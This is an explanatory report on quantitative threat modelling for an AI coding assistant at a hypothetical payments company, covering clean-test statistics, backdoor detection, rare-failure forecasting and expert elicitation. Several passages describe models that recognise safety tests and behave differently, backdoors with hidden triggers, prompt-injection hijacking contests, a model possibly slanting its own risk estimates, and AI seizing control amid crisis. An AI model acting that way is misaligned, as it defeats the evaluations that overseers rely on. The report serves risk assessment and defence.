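Another result makes lost skill a less certain explanation. Even with the tool's help, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found unaided before. Randomised trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, so if only unaided skill had changed, the aided rate should have been higher than the original one. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, the workload affected every examination, or doctors paid less attention even with the tool on. The study is good evidence that detection fell,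 but weaker evidence that lost skill caused it. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would grow or whether practice would reverse it.

An experiment with programmers suggests that people may also learn less when AI helps them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those who had the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. But the quiz came straight after the task, and the experiment did not test whether experts lose skills they already have.

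A modest decline in reviewers' skill could matter at the payments company. If reviewers catch 94 of every 100 missing permission checks at first, and 88 after two years with the assistant, the number they miss doubles from 6 to 12 in every 100.

The company could measure this by planting omissions and asking reviewers to find them without help, starting before the assistant arrives. But it would need about 350 planted omissions in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 94% to 88% in the share they find, which is too many for most teams. An early sign that is easier to track is that reviewers approve changes of the same size faster and with fewer comments. This might only mean that the code has improved, so the company should plant a few omissions in the fastest approvals to check.

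### Shared errors

A company may use a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. This works well only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

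Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying design, tended to make more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Buying the two best models from different developers may therefore provide less protection than a buyer would expect.

The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it does not mean that a second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors. It also does not prove that the models share a defect. Some wrong answers are tempting, and people taking the same test would cluster on them too. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both answer correctly can appear to share an error. The figure also does not show how often two coding assistants would omit the same permission check, since a coding assistant has far more possible answers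 than a multiple-choice test does. The payments company can test that on its own code.

The problem is larger when many companies use the same model, because one event can affect them all at once, even if they are run separately. A vendor may update a hosted model for every customer overnight. A criminal may publish a hidden instruction that works against every assistant built on the same open-weight model. A new version of a popular software library may cause the same errors wherever the model is used.

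Suppose 1,000 payments companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies will fail in an average year, and the chance that more than 30 will fail is less than one in a million. If the companies would all fail together because of a flaw in a model they share, there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all will. Each company faces the same risk in both cases, but only the second could leave a country's shops unable to take payments.

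It could also make recovery harder for each company. The specialists who investigate breaches would have hundreds of clients at once, and customers could not easily move to a working competitor. A company that assumed outside help would be available might badly underestimate its losses.

Companies using the same model would rarely all fail in the same way at the same time, because they give it different instructions, connect it to different code and have different safeguards on its output. An update may break refunds at a company without a payment cap but do little damage at one that has a cap.

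Two early signs of shared errors are that unrelated teams receive the same unusual suggestion and that the second model misses the same planted faults as the first. If each model misses ten of 100 planted faults, and their errors are independent, about one fault should get past both. If six do, the second review adds much less protection than the company thinks. The company can also ask its main competitors, through a trade association, which base models they use.

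### How small harms could add up

Separate harms can make one another worse. Suppose criminals are exploiting flawed refund code, and the payments company loses $2 million a day until it fixes the flaw. With the assistant and skilled developers, the repair takes two days and the loss is $4 million. Without the assistant, skilled developers need four days and the company loses $8 million. With the assistant but out-of-practice developers, the repair takes three days and the loss is $6 million. If the assistant is unavailable and the developers are out of practice, nobody understands the code well enough to repair it quickly, and the work takes 15 days. The company loses $30 million. (All these figures are invented.)

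Adding the two extra losses would have given $10 million. The other $20 million comes from the two problems occurring together. A threat model that lists dependence and lost skill as separate entries would miss most of the loss, even if it described each problem correctly.

Bales (2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. In this threat model, AI causes several different harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and greater concentration of wealth, which interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. The combined damage then causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Examples include human extinction and a permanent dictatorship.

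Bales's argument depends mostly on its second part, the claim that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments. Frequent emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Wealthy people could protect themselves from many of the effects and so have less reason to act. Disinformation could make it harder to agree on what was happening.

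Bales describes three routes from there to catastrophe. A small group could gain extreme and lasting power. People could hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody could correct the results. Or a society already in crisis could fail to stop AI systems from seizing control when a healthier society would have stopped them.

Bales deliberately limits his argument. He assumes that change will be slow enough for people to respond and that no single actor will dominate at the start. He also sets aside most of the benefits of AI to examine how things could go severely wrong. Interactions can also help. He acknowledges, for example, that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He gives no probability for the whole route, and each part could fail. He concludes only that the route is plausible enough to call for further evaluation.

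The payments company therefore cannot use his argument to estimate how likely a catastrophe is or to choose an assistant. Its most useful lesson for a buyer is that threat modellers should look for interactions within and between models. The payments company could add a row to its form for other entries that would make the harm worse or delay the response to it. For the refund chain, the row would list the loss of the assistant, a decline in reviewers' skill, and a failure at many companies on the same day.

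## Judging likelihood when the event has not happened

The payments company now has a list of ways it could suffer a severe loss, and the worst of them have never happened to it. It still needs some idea of how likely each one is. The table lists the evidence it can use.

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | How often a known type of fault appears under the test conditions | Faults that appear only in conditions nobody tested |
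| Incident records | That a harm is possible, and how it happened | How often it happens |
| Near misses | How often the early steps of a chain occur | Whether the later safeguards would have held |
| Comparable events elsewhere | A starting estimate, before any local evidence | Whether the other organisations are similar enough |
| Expert judgement | Estimates for steps that nobody has measured | Whether the experts are right |

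There is no settled way to combine these. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) list this as an open question in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, their report on a workshop of 22 experts. They consider standard AI benchmarks useful for showing that a model can do something, but not for showing how likely or harmful that would be in practice.

### What a run of clean tests proves

If a model's true failure rate is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a clean run very unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

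(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, at least 95% of such test runs would include a failure, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. The rule works well for more than about 30 trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of clean trials needed to bound a rate below a given level: 29 for one in 10, 299 for one in 100 and 2,995 for one in 1,000.

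Suppose a customer-service model gave no dangerous answers to 30,250 test prompts, the number CrowdStrike ran on each model. The upper bound on its failure rate would be about one in 10,000. At 80,000 exchanges a day, the volume IANS reported for one of Airbnb's assistants, the model could still give about eight dangerous answers a day. To bound the rate below one failure a year, testers would need about 88 million prompts with no dangerous answers, three times the number of exchanges in a year.

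The payments company can bound its fault rate more easily because it makes only 1,000 security-sensitive changes a year. With 3,000 clean trials, it could bound the rate at an average of at most one fault a year in those changes. But if a single fault could cost $50 million, one a year is far too many. Bounding the rate at one a century would take 300,000 clean trials.

An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The old agent causes reactions in 0.15% of patients. A doctor who used the bound as an estimate would reject the new agent, even though nothing suggests it is worse. If the doctor first assumes that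 the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, then accounts for the 167 patients, the estimate is 0.022%.

Using the rule of three's upper bound can even make a danger look smaller. One of the paper's authors had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came to 1.8% with the upper bound as the false-alarm rate, and 5.3% with the paper's best estimate of that rate. A company that enters the worst plausible figure at every step of a calculation can therefore overstate or understate the risk.

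### Why the bound is often weaker than it looks

The 30,250 prompts in the example would probably not be independent. CrowdStrike used each of its 50 coding tasks 605 times, and a model that handles a task safely once will often do so again. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ measures how closely results within a group resemble one another, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

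If ρ were only 0.1, the 30,250 prompts would be equivalent to about 490 independent ones. The bound would rise from one in 10,000 to about one in 160, which would allow nearly 500 failures a day at Airbnb's volume. This correction is approximate, but Kaur notes that a more exact method would also weaken the bound. A team with a fixed budget should usually write more tasks and repeat each one less often.

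The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If they don't, a run without failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use. For example, the assistant might write safe code in every test but make errors in an old programming language that only the company's refund system uses. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. Those questions came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the collections resemble real attacks.

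Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found this in several leading Chinese models. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of test awareness. More tests of the same kind would only add evidence about how such a model behaves when tested. The payments company can reduce the problem by taking tasks from its developers' past requests and sending them through the same accounts as ordinary work.

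### How far a clean result should change an estimate

When a test finds no hidden fault, such as a backdoor, the company still needs to know how likely one is to exist. It can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, using the probability of a fault before the test (the prior) and the chance that the test would have caught one.

Suppose the company starts with a 1% probability that its model contains a backdoor. Its test catches 30% of such backdoors and never raises a false alarm. Among 10,000 models like this one, 100 would have a backdoor. The test would catch 30 of these and pass the other 70, along with all 9,900 models without one. A model that passes therefore has a 70 in 9,970 chance of containing a backdoor, or 0.70%. If the test caught 90% of backdoors, only 10 of the 100 would pass, and the probability would fall to 10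 in 9,910, or 0.10%.

In general, for a prior P and a catch rate c:

probability of a fault after a clean test = P(1 − c) / (P(1 − c) + 1 − P)

A test that cannot detect a backdoor does not change the probability that one exists, however many prompts the test contains. Repeating a weak test may not help either. If the first run missed the backdoor because no prompt contained the trigger, the same prompts will miss it again, and the probability stays at 0.70%. Three tests that each catch 30% of backdoors, and miss for unrelated reasons, would lower the probability from 1% to 0.35%.

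The catch rate is therefore as important as the clean result, but Kaur finds that developers almost never publish it. They could measure it with a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault. The payments company's vendor could train 20 copies of its model, each with a different harmless backdoor, and give them to testers who do not know the triggers. If the testers found six of the backdoors, the best estimate of the catch rate would be 30%, though with so few copies the true figure could be from about 12% to 54%. A real saboteur might also hide a backdoor more skilfully than the vendor did.

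Surviving a test is good evidence that a model is acceptable only if acceptable models survive much more often than dangerous ones, so a test that most models fail is not necessarily a good one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of testers can break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones, so the odds that a model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine if it survives. If the team could also break 85% of acceptable models, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.5. A buyer therefore needs to know how often a vendor's testers break acceptable models, as well as how often they break dangerous ones.

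When failures are rare, one failure is much stronger evidence than a clean run. Kaur compares a model that fails once in 10,000 answers with one that fails half as often. A clean run of 520 prompts lowers the odds that a model is the worse of the two by less than 3%, whereas one failure in 520 prompts nearly doubles them. A team that sees one severe failure should not dismiss it just because the other 519 answers were fine.

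### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

Few developers could run 88 million tests before each release, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer tests. Many of their methods use the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. Passing a single test therefore can't establish whether a prompt's failure rate is one in 50 or one in a billion.

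*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this rate for each prompt in a small set, then forecasts the highest rate in a much larger set. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a failure rate of one in a million, or 10 to the power of −6, and the riskiest of 1,000 prompts has a rate of 10 to the power of −4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase in prompts will shrink it by the same proportion. The highest rate would then be about one in 460 among 10,000 prompts, and one in 60 among 100,000. In practice, the researchers transform the ten highest rates so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then extend the line.

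The tests covered several Claude models from 2024. The undesirable behaviour included giving information about dangerous chemicals and choosing answers that would increase the model's own power. The misuse tests used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it falsely reassures developers.

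The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when people start using a model differently or when attackers adapt to it. The forecast also depends on the line staying straight far beyond the data, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that it would not for several common distributions, including the normal distribution. Such a forecast is more informative than finding no failures on the same prompts, but a buyer should treat it as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

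Angell and colleagues use a different method, importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the real model does, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 answers to a prompt, they could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000. Under the rule of three, it would take 30,000 clean answers to put an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the rate. But they also found that harmless rewording could change a prompt's failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt may be badly wrong for another that means the same thing.

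This research is moving quickly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to agents. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no unsafe version of the model. It samples from the original model and periodically shifts effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

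All of these methods require someone to define the failure in advance and find a way to recognise it in thousands of answers. The payments company's vendor could do this for a missing permission check, since it has a copy of the model. The methods would be much less useful against a backdoor, because if no test prompt resembles the trigger, the failure rates of the test prompts can't be used to predict what the trigger would do.

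### When an attacker chooses the attempts

The calculations so far treat failures as random, but an attacker can try many times, keep what works and reuse it. This makes the average success rate a misleading summary of the hijacking contest that CAISI described, in which participants hijacked every model at least once.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 of about 272,000 injection attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

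Even if each attempt had only an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who made 1,000 would have a chance of over 99%. An attacker who found an attack that worked could then use it against other companies with the same model, and might succeed almost every time. Successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

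The average also depends on who took part. A few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results, so the same model could have had a lower rate in a contest with more beginners.

The rates also do not predict how often attacks succeed in the real world. Participants could see the agent's conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A criminal would usually have to find this out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. The contest did not cover attacks that develop over several turns, which might work better. A criminal attacking the payments company could also practise on a private copy of the open-weight model, where nobody would notice the failed attempts.

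In its threat model, the company should separately estimate how likely someone is to target it during the year and how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. If success is close to certain, better average scores will not help much, and the company should concentrate on what a hijacked assistant could do. The organisers have repeated the contest, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A buyer can ask how the exact model did in the latest round and how many attempts attackers needed for their first success.

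### Incident records

In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it. Real attacks of this type would be missing from incident databases because the victims would not know they had anything to report.

Other incidents are missing because people choose not to report them. Jackson and colleagues write that developers tend to publicise successes and leave out failures. They add that many records show that something happened but not which tools or abilities the AI system used. It can be hard to tell how much an AI system contributed to an incident, and the common software vulnerability databases usually do not record its contribution even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of the damage also vary widely between sources.

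Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate, because it does not show how many people used the system without trouble. If a database held 40 reports about an assistant with four million users and 10 about an assistant with 200,000, the second would have fewer reports but five times as many per user. The two groups of users might also differ in how likely they are to report a problem.

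Drug regulators have faced the same problem for decades. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises companies not to estimate a side effect's frequency from voluntary reports. If the side effect never appeared in the trials, they should instead apply the rule of three to the number of trial patients. This can overstate the frequency, but at least the number of patients is known.

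When a drug trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The payments company can ask similar questions of a vendor that claims no serious incidents. If the vendor has 50 customers, has operated for six months and learns of problems only when customers complain, its clean record is very weak evidence that serious incidents are unlikely.

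Counts of weaknesses are easy to mistake for counts of incidents. The security-ratings company Black Kite found critical unpatched vulnerabilities at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026). How many will suffer a breach depends on how often attackers exploit those vulnerabilities. If attackers break into one in 100 of the exposed companies in a year, the breach rate from this cause is 0.34% across all the companies surveyed. If they break into one in ten, it is 3.4%. We cannot tell from the survey which rate is closer, but the finding is a good reason for the payments company to ask its vendor how quickly it installs security updates.

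### Near misses and events elsewhere

A near miss occurs when a reviewer rejects a change that lacks a permission check. A year of such rejections would show how often the first step in the refund chain occurs, but not whether the payment cap works, because the reviewers stopped the chain before it reached the cap. The company has to test the cap separately.

Near misses are useful only if someone records them, and Jackson and colleagues note that these records are poor for catastrophic AI risks. Reports of near misses can also increase because people have become better at spotting them, as may happen when reviewers report twice as many omissions after a training course. Planting omissions can help the company tell whether the assistant or the reviewers have changed.

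Other organisations' losses can provide a prior, as the old contrast agent did for the new one. If 2,000 payments companies had operated for ten years and three of them had lost more than $50 million through a software flaw, the rate would be three losses in 20,000 company-years, or 0.015% a year. If the company compared itself only with the 200 firms closest to its own size, and one of them had had such a loss, the rate would be 0.05% a year. Neither comparison is clearly right, so the company should record both and explain how it differs from each group. It should also check how many of those years came before developers used AI assistants.

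A clean record across many companies can be weaker evidence than it looks if they all use the same model. If 1,000 companies used an assistant for three years without a severe failure, and each company's year counted as an independent trial, the rule of three would bound the rate at 0.1% per company per year. But if the most worrying cause is a flaw in the shared model that would affect all the companies at once, the record is closer to three trials than to 3,000. Three clean trials rule out almost nothing, since the exact upper bound is 63%.

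### Asking experts

Some steps will still have no measured probability, such as a criminal finding a flaw before the company does. For these, analysts can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from people who know the subject. The structure helps to limit some errors that occur in ordinary meetings, where people tend to defer to the most senior person, stay close to the first number they hear and give ranges that are too narrow.

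The payments company could bring together six people, including a fraud investigator, a developer who works on refunds and a security tester from outside. A facilitator would give them the same evidence and ask how likely it is that, if refund code without a permission check goes live, a criminal exploits it within 30 days. Each person would privately write down a low, a high and a best estimate, with reasons. The group would then see all the answers without names, discuss why they differ, and estimate again in private. This is broadly the Delphi method. Some facilitators also ask practice questions with known answers, so that they can give more weight to people whose 90% ranges contain the truth about nine times in ten.

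The facilitator should report the individual estimates as well as the average. Estimates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% have a median of 0.1% and a mean of 0.37%, and neither figure shows that the experts disagree by a factor of 100.

Analysts have used expert judgement in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies, but its record on severe AI risks is hard to assess because the events have mostly not happened. Jackson and colleagues report that few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well, and that experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have no data to start from. Some workshop participants thought that skilled general forecasters could match specialists on certain questions, but others doubted this for highly technical ones. Jackson and colleagues also warn that analysts often turn to experts to make up for inadequate tests. If the payments company can measure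 how often its reviewers miss an omission, it should do so instead of asking six people to estimate the rate.

Experts are scarce and expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models in their place. The workshop's participants disagreed about this. Those in favour pointed to recent work in which models' risk estimates correlated closely with those of human experts or with known answers. However, a close correlation does not make the estimates accurate. If a model's estimates were always a hundred times too low, they would correlate perfectly with the correct ones. The model would rank the risks correctly, but its estimates would mislead a company deciding whether it could tolerate one of them.

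Jackson and colleagues review research that gives reasons for caution. One study found that models' estimates were biased towards well-documented situations and that different models gave inconsistent answers. Another, on cybersecurity, found the estimates coherent and plausible in direction, but nobody has shown that they are accurate in absolute terms. Human experts also disagree on these questions, so researchers have no reliable answers to score the models against.

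Using language models to make these estimates is also circular, because the models use the same technology whose risks are in question. A capable model might detect the purpose of an estimate and slant it. Jackson and colleagues do not think this rules out using language models, but they want more validation and human oversight. They also expect policymakers to trust a model's estimate less than a human expert's, even when the model forecasts better.

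After its experts have given their first estimates, the payments company could ask a language model for considerations they missed. Waiting until then keeps the model's answer from influencing those estimates. The company should not treat ten answers from one model as the views of ten experts, since the answers are likely to share the same errors. It also should not ask the assistant's own base model how likely the assistant is to contain a backdoor.

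## Combining the steps into an estimate

The payments company now has a figure for each step of the refund chain and can combine these into an estimate for the whole chain. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to keep track of which figures are measurements, which come from another setting and which are guesses, so the company should note this beside each one.

### The refund chain as an event tree

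The event tree starts with one extra flawed change, meaning a change that would have been sound without the assistant.

- The reviewer catches the flaw (95%), and nobody loses anything.
- The reviewer misses it (5%).
  - No criminal exploits it within a year (99.5%).
  - A criminal exploits it (0.5%).
    - The payment cap or the finance team stops the fraud early (90%), and the loss is smaller.
    - The loss reaches $50 million (10%).

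Multiplying the probabilities along the worst path gives 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.1, or one chance in 40,000 for each extra flaw. The table starts with the number of changes and shows how many remain after each step.

| Step | Figure | Expected number a year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-sensitive changes | 1,000 | 1,000 | The company's records |
| Extra flawed changes | Flaw rate rises from 19% to 27.2% | 82 | Borrowed from CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 |
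| Flaws that review misses | 5% | 4.1 | A guess, which the company could check by planting flaws |
| Flaws that criminals exploit within a year | 0.5% | 0.0205 | Expert judgement |
| Losses of $50 million | 1 exploit in 10 | 0.00205 | Expert judgement; tests of the payment cap could improve it |

The extra risk is therefore about 0.2% a year, and the expected annual loss is 0.00205 × $50 million, or $102,500. This is an average, since the company would lose nothing in almost every year and $50 million in a very rare one.

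The borrowed flaw rates deserve the most suspicion. Using them means assuming that every change mentions something that affects the assistant the way mentioning Tibet affected DeepSeek-R1, and that code written without the assistant would have flaws 19% of the time. The tree also covers only one year, and a flaw that stayed in the code for three years would be about three times as likely to cause a loss.

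Reviewers might also come to trust the assistant too much. If they missed 20% of flaws instead of 5%, 16.4 of the 82 extra flaws would get through, and the expected loss would rise to $410,000.

Even that is too low, because reviewers who trust the assistant would also miss more of the 190 flaws that the code would have contained anyway. Without the assistant, 9.5 flaws get past review; with it, 54.4 do (20% of all 272). The additional 44.9 flaws create an extra risk of 2.2% a year and an expected loss of about $1.1 million. Most of this comes from weaker review rather than worse code, so a company that tested only the assistant's code would miss the larger part of the problem.

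### Ranges and Monte Carlo simulation

A single figure for each step doesn't show how little the company knows about some of them. The company could instead give each step a range that its experts think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The ranges in this example are invented.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra flawed changes | 41 | 82 | 164 |
| Flaws that review misses | 1.25% | 5% | 20% |
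| Flaws that criminals exploit within a year | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Exploits that cost $50 million | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |

Multiplying all the low figures gives an extra risk of about 0.0009% a year, and multiplying all the high ones gives 49%. That range is too wide to be useful, and it exaggerates the uncertainty, because the four figures are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction.

Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by trying many combinations. A computer picks a random value for each input, with values near the middle of its range more likely than values near the ends. It multiplies the four values, records the result and starts again. After 10,000 rounds, the company can sort the results and see how often the risk exceeded any given level.

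If each figure is as likely to be half its middle value as double it, with other multiples treated the same way, 90% of the results fall between about 0.01% and 4% a year. The median is still 0.2%, but the average is about 1% because a few very high results pull it up. The expected loss is then roughly $500,000, about five times the estimate from single figures, although none of the middle figures has changed.

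The simulation can also show which uncertainty matters most. Here, uncertainty about the chance that a criminal exploits a flaw accounts for about 60% of the estimate's spread on a logarithmic scale. Uncertainty about the number of extra flaws accounts for only about 5%, so more tests of the assistant's code would barely narrow the estimate. The company would learn more by asking fraud investigators how often criminals find such flaws.

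The rounds represent uncertainty about the inputs, not luck from year to year. They also treat the inputs as unrelated, but an expert who is pessimistic about reviewers may be pessimistic about criminals too, which would widen the range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* deals with this by taking all the values in a round from the same expert.

### A six-step method and its results for cyberattacks

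That paper, from the research organisation SaferAI, sets out a fuller procedure for estimating how much AI adds to a risk:

1. Choose the scenarios to model. For cyberattacks, the paper's categories of attacker, target and method allow 560 combinations, so analysts keep a small set of plausible and important ones.
2. Describe each scenario with four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
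3. Estimate these quantities without AI, using historical records and past cases.
4. Choose a measure of what an AI model can do, usually a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates with Monte Carlo simulation.

The researchers checked the third step by sending an expert reviewer twelve probabilities with the reasons for each, having falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons. He objected to all three. A test with one reviewer is weak evidence that the process works, but the payments company could easily repeat it with its own experts.

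The company could also use most of the method, although SaferAI designed it to assess attackers who use AI rather than tools that make mistakes. The company would not need a benchmark, because it can measure the assistant's flaw rate on its own code.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine types of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In seven of the nine, the estimated annual damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than with no useful AI, and it rose most for amateur phishing. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve all the tasks in both benchmarks. In some scenarios the estimates rose mainly because AI led to more attacks, and in others because it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

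The estimated damage fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Language models stood in for the experts in these scenarios, and the reasons given were that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the shape of the ranges. The estimates without AI had long tails, and the language models often replaced them with narrower, more symmetric ranges, which lowered the average. The shape of the range had the opposite effect on the payments company's estimate, multiplying it by five.

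Human experts made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The language models' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language models'.

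The other eight results may therefore be too low. But the models also ignore any improvement in defences, which would make the results too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The work is more useful for showing where experts disagree, since a reader who doubts a result can find the input that led to it.

### A network for deciding when a risk is too high

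Some analysts only want to know whether a risk has crossed a limit, rather than estimate the annual damage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits that AI developers set for themselves. Many of these limits depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and treat a model as risky above a certain level of ability and safe below it.

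They propose a Bayesian network instead. Each point in the network has several possible states, with a probability for each. In their phishing example, the points include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well attackers can choose their targets, and how many attacks they send. The network then gives a probability for each level of risk, such as low, medium, high or intolerable. When new evidence arrives, the network updates every probability that depends on it.

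A small network for the payments company shows how this works. Suppose there is an 80% chance that reviewers are careful and miss 5% of flaws, and a 20% chance that they have become too trusting and miss 20%. On average they miss 8%, so the 82 extra flaws create a risk of 0.33% a year. The company then plants one flaw, and a reviewer misses it.

A trusting reviewer is four times as likely to miss a flaw as a careful one, so one missed flaw raises the probability that reviewers are too trusting from 20% to 50%. The expected miss rate becomes 12.5%, and the extra risk rises to 0.51%. If the company had set a limit of 0.5%, that one miss would have put it over. The company could plant ten more flaws the same week to check whether the single miss had raised the estimate too much.

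The proposals from Jackson and colleagues and Murray and colleagues differ more in purpose than in method. Murray and colleagues estimate the dollar losses from particular attacks, while Jackson and colleagues use a network to model how a wider set of conditions, including defences, affects the chance of crossing a threshold. Jackson and colleagues prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation usually needs historical data, but Murray and colleagues run their simulation on a Bayesian network and use experts' estimates where data is missing.

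Networks can also become unmanageable. A two-state point that depends on ten other two-state points needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of their states. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues also notes that standard networks cannot represent feedback, such as attackers changing their methods after a company improves its defences.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

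The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to model systemic risks. The Jackson workshop report points out that Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. The report also finds no consensus on what those methods are. Two developers could therefore use methods as different as the two above, and a regulator would have no agreed way to compare their results.

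The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. That exception is hard to apply because a developer may need a good risk model to know whether a simpler one has missed something.

Developers do not have to follow the Code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. The chapter covers providers of models, not providers of systems built on them, so it does not require the payments company to do any threat modelling.

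### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose the company has three safeguards against a flawed refund change: automated tests, human review and the payment cap. Each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a common cause that defeats all three, such as the safeguards' designers misunderstanding the refund rules. The common cause occurs one time in 1,000. The other failures coincide less than once in a million, so they hardly affect the total. The chance that all three safeguards fail is therefore about one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than in the first calculation.

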